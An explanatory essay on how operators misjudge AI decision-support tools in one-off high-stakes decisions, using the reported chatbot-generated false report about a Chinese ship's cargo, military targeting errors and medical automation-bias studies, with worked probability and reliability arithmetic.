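# How operators come to understand the failures of AI tools used in single critical decisions

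## What is a single critical decision, and how does an AI tool's error enter it?

A single critical decision is a high-stakes decision that someone makes once and cannot easily reverse, so an error cannot average out over later cases. Examples include boarding a foreign ship, ordering the evacuation of a town, and starting irreversible surgery. Many people who face such decisions now have a *decision-support tool*, a system that gives an alarm, assessment, recommendation or report but leaves the formal decision to a person. An *operator* is anyone who uses the tool's output to make, approve or prepare that decision. Operators include both the commander who gives the order and the analyst whose report the commander reads.

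Reliability is much easier to judge in a long stream of similar decisions. A radiology department, for example, may read thousands of scans a year with software that marks suspicious spots. The software misses some tumours and marks some harmless shadows. Any of these errors may be grave for a patient, but the department finds out about many of them from biopsies and follow-up scans. It can count them, compare the count with that of unaided readers, and adjust the software or the way its staff use it. The commander with one ship cannot do this. If the information is wrong, the commander finds out when the boarding party opens the crates, and the lesson can only help some later commander with a different ship. Sometimes even the outcome does not show whether the information was sound. A mayor who evacuates a town below a dam that then holds still does not know whether the warning was unreasonable.

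Whether a decision counts as single depends partly on whether someone is making it or affected by it. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* on Lavender, a system for designating Hamas targets in Gaza. Soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, although evidence suggested that up to one in ten were wrong. An officer who approves many targets is making a series of decisions with an error rate, but a family whose home is wrongly selected faces only one decision, and the system's correct choices elsewhere do not help them. A single critical decision can therefore be part of a routine series, and the tool's output may not distinguish it from the rest.

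### Alarm, recommendation, drafted report

A tool can enter a decision by raising an alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer registered an apparent American missile launch, and the officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to alert his superiors because he believed, correctly, that the alarm was false. An alarm carries very little information, and the operator has to decide whether to believe it. The tool also affects decisions when it is silent, because people who count on an alarm may stop looking for themselves.

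A recommendation goes further and names an action. Air Force Times, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that software produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the 2026 American campaign against Iran, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. One of those strikes hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating gives outdated data as the likely cause. According to CNN's sources, the intelligence behind the coordinates did not show that the school was there.

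People disagree about how much of this to blame on the software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blame people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report relayed by The Decoder. Both views may be correct, but the dispute makes little difference to an operator who receives the coordinates, because a precise location looks the same whether the record behind it is a week old or ten years old.

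The third way an error can enter is through a drafted report, which the tool writes or helps to write and on which others act. This is the hardest to notice because the person who decides may not know that a tool was involved. Recent language models have made such reports common. According to PBS, older military AI consisted of models trained on specific data for one task, whereas the armed forces now build general language models into systems that combine satellite images, social media feeds and intercepted communications. An operator could at least ask how often a single-task model had been right. A general chatbot will answer questions about almost anything, and a good record at summarising documents is little evidence of how well it identifies cargo.

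### The Chinese ship

CNN first reported the clearest public example of the drafted report on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated through the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to intercept the ship but stopped when officials re-examined the intelligence and found a chatbot behind it.

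The incident began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, the document that lists a vessel's goods. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the reporting came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. By then, Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) had reported that the agencies viewed such a tool as a "crazy, drunk friend". In the same year, the US standards institute NIST warned that generative AI can make false statements with apparent confidence, a warning that Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* mentions alongside the incident. Both warnings describe a *failure mode*, a particular way in which a tool goes wrong. This one is called hallucination, in which the system produces something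 false that sounds credible. The analyst could have known that any answer might be a hallucination, but could not tell from the wording whether this one was. The analyst could, however, have compared the answer with the reporting on the manifest.

Accounts differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst then combined the sources. According to Hindustan Times, the chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications. According to The Indian Express, the analyst fed in the mixture. The difference affects what the analyst could have known. An analyst who assembled the inputs by hand would have seen each one and could have asked which of them supported the claim about nuclear components. If the system fetched and combined them, the analyst may have seen a conclusion that didn't show which parts came from which source, and would have had to ask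 for the sources and then open them.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This step probably did the most damage. Ynetnews points out that military decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable. The analyst knew that the claim had come from a chatbot, but officials seem to have learned this only when they looked into the report later. The analyst could have added a line saying where the identification came from. Without it, readers could not tell this report from one that a cargo specialist had worked on for a week.

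*AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, from Israel National News, reports that four people told CNN the military then moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The officers in charge knew that a clash with a Chinese vessel could bring the two countries into open conflict, but they could not know whether anyone had checked the claim. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which verification procedures, if any, the report passed through. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how the military must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. An officer who took the report's format as proof of a check was therefore relying on a check that no common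 rule guaranteed. Any reader could still have asked for the underlying intelligence.

Someone eventually caught the error, but how is less clear than some retellings suggest. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information, while Perfil reports that officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies in how the cargo had been identified. Keating holds that CNN's account does not establish how the error was discovered, and his caution seems right because The Indian Express gives no source for its detail. How it was found matters because, if Perfil's version is correct, the government already had the evidence against the claim when the analyst typed the question, and anyone along the way could have found it. If a chance remark or a lucky suspicion exposed the chatbot instead, the same procedures might well let the next false report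 through.

This story needs to be treated with caution because it rests on unnamed people who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. The many other press reports retell CNN's article, so they add no confirmation. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions, and the ship's name and the exact date are not public. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot check the claim that the report was "entirely false". The remark that it "almost started a war" is one person's judgement. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate both this incident and the Minab strike. In their letter, they refer to a "potential" hallucination, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish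 either failure.

The tool is also unknown, and may have been a commercial chatbot or a government one. The Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, came with a promise to help personnel do research and format documents, which is roughly what the analyst used AI for, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* leaves open whether it was the tool involved. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. Almost all of those prompts must have had routine results, and a question about a manifest would look much like the others.

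### What kind of mistake was it?

Keating calls the incident a textbook case of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists were running experiments on it long before chatbots existed. It leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice from a tool, as the boarding would have been. An *omission error* is failing to notice or act because the tool gave no warning. If the ship had carried real weapons components and the chatbot had described them as pump parts, the analyst would have filed nothing and the ship would have sailed on. No aircraft would have taken off, and no source would have had anything to tell CNN. Because omission errors leave few traces, commission errors probably make up a larger share of the publicly known cases than of all cases.

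The label may well fit the analyst, though to be sure we would have to know what checking the analyst did and whether there was contrary evidence in view. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts used to these tools may be readier to trust them. The label fits the commanders badly. They trusted a colleague's report in a familiar format and apparently did not know they were relying on automation, so a warning to be wary of AI would have given them nothing to act on. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed before AI, and that they never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the origin of the data. If she is right, the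 chatbot made an old fault worse, and fixing it depends as much on how reports record their sources as on how people feel about machines.

Distrust can also cause errors. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a tool's advice when following it would have been better. An officer who has read about the Chinese ship might now reject every report that involved a chatbot, including one that is true. Petrov was right to disbelieve the warning in 1983, but the same disbelief during a real attack would have been a different kind of catastrophe. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This definition alone doesn't help an operator facing a single decision, who does not know whether the tool is right this time.

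The operator does have a *mental model*, a set of working beliefs about what the tool can do and where it fails. These beliefs can go wrong in ordinary ways. One operator might assume that a system on a classified government network must be more reliable than the chatbot on a phone, although a former senior official described the internal tools to CNN as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Another might see a chatbot summarise fifty documents well and conclude that it can identify machine parts. Nobody has reported what the analyst in this case believed.

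A better mental model can help only if the tool's errors follow some pattern. Some errors are scattered, with nothing to mark the cases in which they occur, so an operator can learn only roughly how frequent they are. Others form a *failure pattern*, a recognisable kind of case in which the tool errs more often than usual. Minab looks like part of such a pattern. A system that draws on outdated records will tend to be wrong about places that have changed since the last update, and an operator who knows this can ask how old the information is for any target. Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting system, has reportedly changed the system so that it reviews its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

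The ship case is harder to classify. One source told CNN that similar hallucinations had happened elsewhere in the intelligence community, but analysts can't use that to anticipate errors unless they know where the false answers cluster. Perhaps they cluster in questions about manifests or technical goods, or in questions where the person asking has already mentioned nuclear weapons. If so, the next analyst could learn to be suspicious of such a question before asking it. Otherwise, the analyst's only protection is to check every answer that matters against the original documents.

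## Why does a rare error matter so much when a decision is made only once?

A commander with a ship in view may doubt that checking every important answer against the original documents is worth the wait. If the tool errs in 2% of cases and a human analyst in 5%, a commander who follows the tool runs a 2% risk of acting on a false claim, compared with 5% for one who follows the analyst. These risks are the same whether the commander makes one decision or a thousand. If a thousand commanders each faced one such decision, about 20 would act on a false claim if they all followed the tool, and about 50 if they all followed analysts. Similarly, a patient who will have only one operation has good reason to choose the surgeon who loses fewer patients.

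Under the expected-value view, a commander takes each option, multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by its probability, and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the smallest total. The view is right that making a decision only once does not change the probability of an error. It also answers the common objection that an AI tool might be wrong this time, since an operator who refuses the tool for that reason may end up relying on a person who is more likely to be wrong.

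But the tool can err less often than the analyst and still have the greater expected loss. If the tool errs 2% of the time and loses 1,000 units per error, while the analyst errs 5% of the time and loses 100, the expected loss is 20 units with the tool and 5 with the analyst. The commander also needs the error rates for this ship, which may be very different. And the commander may not have to choose between trusting the tool and trusting the analyst, because someone could check the tool's answer.

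### The average and the case at hand

An error rate is an average over a collection of cases, some of them easier than others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides an example. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that times people on tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI systems on the same tasks. The language model GPT-5 completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A user whose task is in the failing third has no chance of success, even though the average success rate is about half.

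How often an AI tool succeeds also depends on the kind of work. The Russian site ixbt.com relays OpenAI's published figures on how often its AI agents complete research tasks for its staff (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 72% of those that involved answering technical questions, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

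A tool can make fewer errors than a person on average and still be more likely to err in the case at hand. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 980 are routine and 20 are unusual. The tool makes 10 errors in the routine cases and 8 in the unusual ones, while an analyst makes 47 errors in the routine cases and 3 in the unusual ones. Overall, the tool errs in 1.8% of cases and the analyst in 5%. In the unusual cases, however, the tool errs 40% of the time and the analyst 15%.

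Single critical decisions often arise in unusual situations, such as when a war has just begun or an enemy is trying to deceive, and there may be few earlier examples to learn from. This makes *distribution shift* likely, meaning that the cases a tool now meets differ from those it was built or tested on. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) lists the absence of unusual scenarios from training data among the root causes of failure.

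The Patriot air-defence system underwent such a shift in Iraq. On 22 March 2003, two days into the American-led invasion, a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the system had identified the jet as a missile of the kind that attacks air defences, and the soldiers acted on its recommendation. The US had expected heavy missile attacks, so it let its Patriot batteries in Iraq operate with a good deal of autonomy. But the coalition soon controlled the air, and most of what the batteries detected was friendly aircraft. There were other causes too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the system that tells friend from foe had also failed.

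Under distribution shift, the tool's better average is weak evidence about the case at hand, so the operator needs to know how both the tool and the person do on cases like it. The shift does not prove that the operator should prefer a person's judgement to the tool's, because people also do worse on unfamiliar cases, sometimes much worse. A human crew with poor communications might also have taken the Tornado for a missile.

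### How often is an alarm true?

Even if the Patriot system had recognised aircraft as well in Iraq as it did in testing, most of the missile warnings its crews received could still have been false, because aircraft far outnumbered missiles. According to a Defense Science Board task force cited by Brookings, the first 30 days of combat saw 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false identifications and at most nine true ones, so fewer than one in five of its missile warnings would have been true.

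How much a rare error matters depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the event is before anyone considers the tool's output. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it sounds on one in a thousand of the occasions when there is no attack. If an attack is under way on one occasion in 100,000, ten million occasions will include 100 attacks, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound about 10,000 times when there is no attack, so only about 1% of its alarms will be true.

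Bayes' rule gives the same result without the counting. The rule says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence:

P(attack given alarm) = P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The alarm can sound in an attack or without one, so P(alarm) is the sum of the two possibilities:

P(alarm) = 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999 ≈ 0.00101

The top line is 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.0000099. Dividing it by 0.00101 gives about 0.0098, or just under 1%.

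A maker could truthfully advertise this alarm as 99.9% accurate, since it gives the right signal on 99.9% of occasions. On nearly all of those occasions, nothing happened and the alarm stayed silent. An operator who hears it and thinks "this is almost never wrong" has confused the chance of an alarm when there is no attack, which is 0.1%, with the chance that there is no attack when the alarm sounds, which is 99%.

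The alarm is still very useful. When it sounds, the probability of an attack rises nearly a thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. That is enough to justify waking people up and checking other sensors, but nowhere near enough to justify launching missiles in return. When the alarm is silent, the probability of an attack falls to about 1 in 10 million.

The same alarm also deserves more belief in some circumstances than in others:

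| Attack under way on | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|
| 1 occasion in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 occasion in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 occasion in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 occasion in 100 | 91% |

An officer in Petrov's position therefore has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Nobody can look this up, because there is no useful record of how often nuclear attacks happen. Two competent officers could hear the same alarm and reasonably disagree about whether to believe it if one thinks the political situation is much more dangerous than the other does.

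The same arithmetic applies to written claims. Very few ships carry components for nuclear weapons. If an analyst asked a chatbot about thousands of manifests, and it wrongly reported such components in one of every thousand harmless ones, most of its reports of them would probably be false. The analyst presumably had some reason to ask about the Chinese ship, and that reason would make such components more likely there than on a random ship. But a surprising claim still needs better evidence than an ordinary one from the same tool.

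### How much can testing show?

An operator who doubts a tool's error rate can test it. Suppose the tool gets 300 out of 300 test cases right. If its true error rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1% and lower when p is higher. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n trials without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. To show that a tool errs less than once in 10,000 cases, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without an error.

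This limit is cautious, and the tool's error rate may well be far below 1%. Someone who began with no idea of the rate could reasonably put the chance of an error on the next similar case at about 1 in 300. But 300 correct answers are not enough to tell whether the tool errs once in 200 cases or once in a million.

Tests of military tools can be far smaller than this. Johnson describes a thesis by Daniel Edwards of the Naval Postgraduate School on using a laser to defend a ship against a swarm of drones. Edwards trained several machine-learning methods to predict whether a given way of choosing targets would win the engagement, and tested each on 34 or 35 simulated engagements. The methods were right between 77% and 97% of the time. The best result was 33 out of 34, but with so few trials the true error rate could be as high as 13%. The one error was of the more dangerous kind, a predicted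 win that the ship's side lost. The ship's side won 89% of all simulations with the way of choosing targets used in that test, so always predicting a win would have scored nearly as well.

Larger tests can detect rarer failures, but only up to a limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out this limit for software that controls aircraft. Their example was a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. A tester would expect to wait about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

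Fixing each fault as it appears does not help enough either. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which researchers removed faults from a program one at a time. The first few repairs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to about 0.3%, but the next three together cut it only to about 0.08%. The remaining faults caused failures less and less often, so they took longer and longer to find. If the trend had continued, finding the last fault that had to be removed for the program to meet the aircraft standard would have taken about 340,000 years. Running several programs side by side does not easily solve the problem, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

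These results do not carry over directly to a tool that an operator consults once. Flight software that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in a ten-hour mission, and a failure on any of them could bring the aircraft down. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so p has to be very small when n is large. For one question to a chatbot, n is 1. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very high reliability for a system if it rarely receives inputs and they can test it much faster than it runs in practice. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing become 16 days.

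The main obstacle to testing a decision-support tool is a shortage of realistic cases with known answers. A chatbot can answer 30,000 test questions quickly, but if a specialist needs ten minutes to establish each correct answer, preparing them takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. The questions must also resemble the ones operators will ask in a critical decision, and nobody has 30,000 manifests from ships that might be carrying nuclear components. When the developer changes the model, the tester has to work out how many of the earlier results still apply.

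Specialists have long disagreed about how much reliability testers can claim. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers the levels that science can justify "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case and that doing so can reveal ways to reduce risk, although it's unlikely to be practical in every case. Both positions have much the same implication for an operator. A reliability figure is useful if the tests resembled the decision at hand, so the operator should ask whether they did.

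### Success half the time and success four times in five

Present-day language models fail far more often than the software that worried Butler and Finelli, so testers can measure their failure rates, but the best-known measurements can mislead an operator. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a given chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The most quoted figure is for a 50% chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, METR (2026) put it at 11 hours and 59 minutes. The horizon for an 80% chance was only about 1 hour and 10 minutes. An operator who wants the model to fail one time in five instead of one time in two has to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

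Both numbers come from one curve. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, several times each, and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the horizon for a success rate p is:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so the horizon of 70 minutes implies that β is about 0.6. For p = 0.99 the bracket equals 1/99, and the horizon drops to about 20 seconds. That last figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and because a few faulty tasks could change the result greatly. Even the 80% figure is uncertain, because models sometimes fail tasks that ought to be very easy, and a few such failures flatten the curve. Other reasonable curves give 80% horizons up to twice as long, but they still leave a wide gap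 between what the model can do half the time and what it does dependably.

Newer models have longer horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The full title of its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that task lengths double every 3.6 months. An operator who reads such a headline should ask how often the model finishes tasks of that length.

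AI systems seem to perform worse on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, calculates that they reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Part of the difference may come from how people measure task length, because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, whereas a company's experts know their own systems and work much faster. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports Naam's general point. Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

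The tasks that analysts and commanders face may be among the hardest for these systems. METR's earlier tasks had answers that a computer could check. The November update added some that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Deciding whether an ambiguous manifest shows parts for a weapon also takes some judgement, but tests in software or research design do not measure a chatbot's error rate on manifests.

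Consistency is another part of dependability. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test for financial and business analysts correctly on all five attempts. On the other 37.5%, it was wrong at least once. An operator in a hurry usually asks a question only once, and if it is one of those questions, the answer may be right or wrong.

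Reliability may improve quickly. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, so later models could reliably complete a task that today's model fails one time in five. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have given its agents different tasks as the models improved. If operators do the same, they may not see fewer errors even as their tools get better.

### When is a check worth the delay?

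The commander does not need to know the tool's error rate exactly to decide whether to check its answer. A check is worth making if it is expected to save more than the delay costs. The expected saving is:

probability of an error × chance that the check detects it × loss avoided

Suppose a commander reads a chatbot's report that a ship is carrying weapons components, and the report has a 5% chance of being wrong. Boarding a harmless ship could start a conflict, so we count it as 1,000 units of harm. A specialist could check the original intelligence in six hours and would detect an error 80% of the time. Waiting for the specialist therefore prevents an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 units of harm. But if the report is true, the delay gives the ship a 10% chance of getting away, which we count as 200 units of harm. Waiting therefore also causes an expected 0.95 × 0.1 × 200 = 19 units of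 harm. This is less than the harm it prevents, so the commander should wait.

With these figures, the check is worth making whenever the report has more than about a 2.4% chance of being wrong. By the rule of three, the commander would need about 120 error-free trials on similar reports to be confident that the risk was lower than that. If the check is quick enough that the ship has only one chance in a thousand of getting away meanwhile, it is worth making at any error rate above about 1 in 4,000, and ruling out such a rate would take about 12,000 error-free trials. When a check carries so little risk and the action is dangerous, almost no realistic test record is good enough to justify skipping the check.

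A rare error matters so much in a single critical decision because the commander has far more to lose from one report than from one cargo record. Suppose the same chatbot, with the same 5% error rate, sorted routine cargo records, and each mistake caused one unit of loss. A check that detects 80% of errors would prevent an average loss of 0.04 units per record, which is probably less than the specialist's time is worth.

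The calculation depends heavily on the chance that the check detects an error. A specialist who opens the original intelligence may find that it never mentioned weapons, while someone who asks the same chatbot whether it is sure may learn very little. In the example above, a check that detects only 5% of errors would save 2.5 units, less than the 19 lost to the delay. A check can also reject a true report, which makes it less worthwhile.

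Sometimes delay does more harm than the error would. Suppose a tool warns a mayor that the dam above the town is about to fail. A needless evacuation would do 10 units of harm. An engineer could inspect the dam in two hours and would catch 90% of false warnings, but if the dam is failing, the delay would do 100 units of harm in lost lives. If the warning has an even chance of being true, waiting prevents an expected 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 units of harm and causes an expected 0.5 × 100 = 50. The mayor should order the evacuation at once and send the engineer while people are leaving. With these figures, that remains the better choice as long as the warning has more than about an 8% chance of being true. If it is like the alarm that is right 1% of the time, the mayor should wait for the engineer.

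The hardest cases are those where either an error or a delay could kill people. A Patriot crew that waits to confirm a target may save a friendly pilot, or may die if the target is a missile. Waiting can sometimes be made less dangerous. Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 report on such incidents for the Center for Naval Analyses, argues in the Brookings article for letting unmanned systems take more of the risk. They can hold their fire or move closer to see whether a threat is real, and if it is, the loss may be only a machine.

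## Why do people miss the errors of a tool that is usually right?

People who use a tool that is nearly always right often read its answer, find it plausible and act on it without considering whether a check would be worth the delay.

Operators miss these errors partly because their attention is limited. If one of an operator's six screens shows the output of a tool that has been right hundreds of times, the operator has good reason to watch the other five. In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on *complacency*, which means monitoring a tool less closely than the task requires. They concluded that it arises mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that experts are prone to it as well as novices.

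Attention can also shift within a single task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without prompts from an AI system. On the cancers that the system missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked less often and more briefly in these cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers' misses were omission errors, and difficult images cannot explain the drop because the readers saw the same images both times. The experiment was small, though, and the researchers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors, so the drop in an ordinary clinic may be smaller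 or larger.

An operator who studies a case closely can also miss an error by relying on the tool's output instead of looking for other evidence. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information". It also cites a study of cases in which software wrongly diagnosed a heart rhythm disorder from electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in a tenth of cases. A clinician can check such a diagnosis against the recording, and in most of these cases someone evidently did, or had another reason to doubt it.

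*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Sánchez suggests a possible explanation, though he stresses that nobody has tested it directly. If a system marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can check it by looking at the spot. If a chatbot proposes a diagnosis in fluent prose, checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis without help. The analyst who asked about the Chinese ship faced the same difficulty as someone checking the chatbot's diagnosis. Testing the answer meant going back to the reporting on the manifest, which was the work the chatbot had seemed to save.

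*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Someone who already has an answer can compare it with the tool's and notices when the two differ.

### The first failure

A long run of right answers makes the first wrong one harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of automation bias research by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. The review found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low.

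A likely explanation is that people whose tool varies in accuracy see failures early and keep checking, while people whose tool is always accurate learn that checking is a waste of time. If a check takes ten minutes, an operator who checks 300 right answers has spent 50 hours and found nothing. It is sensible to stop checking after that, but those 300 answers may all have been to routine questions.

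Kahn and colleagues infer that more accurate tools make automation bias more likely. But the finding compares steady accuracy with varying accuracy, so it leaves open whether people check a tool that is right 99% of the time less than one that is right 95% of the time. Even if they do, the more accurate tool may still be safer. Suppose one tool errs in 50 of 1,000 cases and its operators catch half of the errors, so they act on 25. Another errs in 10 cases, but its more complacent operators catch only two, so they act on eight. A commander should prefer the second tool, but if it errs, its operators have an 80% chance of acting on the error, compared with 50% for the first.

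Spotting a rare error also takes skill, and people may lose skill when a tool does part of their work. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the tool came into routine use. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

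### Wrong answers with and without time pressure

Recent reviews cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) report that time pressure makes automation bias more common. This is to be expected, because checking is the easiest step to skip and an unchecked report looks as finished as a checked one.

People also follow wrong answers when nobody is hurrying them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 people. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tend to have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Some participants could consult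 a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which did not test time pressure, participants with a chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those without one when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. They were free to ignore it, yet they consulted it on more than half of the questions. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

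The second experiment added time pressure. Correct answers from the chatbot made up for some of the accuracy participants lost by hurrying, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. In the third experiment, participants earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they were right. This improved their performance and may have weakened the effect of the chatbot's wrong answers, but did not remove it. Time pressure is therefore not the whole cause, and giving operators another hour may achieve little unless they use it to check the tool's answer.

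The Wharton figures also help to explain why people rely on the chatbot. If people gain 25 points when it is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, using it improves results on average as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. Most tools that people use at work are right far more often than that, so following them without much thought usually works. But these were puzzles, and someone about to board a ship would have far stronger reasons to think twice. They would also find the answer much harder to check than the answer to a puzzle.

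### Radiologists with simulated advice

Professionals follow wrong advice in their own field as well. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They gave each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system but was in fact chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

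| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. The ten correct suggestions at the start gave little reason for trust, because an adviser who is wrong a quarter of the time would still get ten in a row right about once in 18 attempts.

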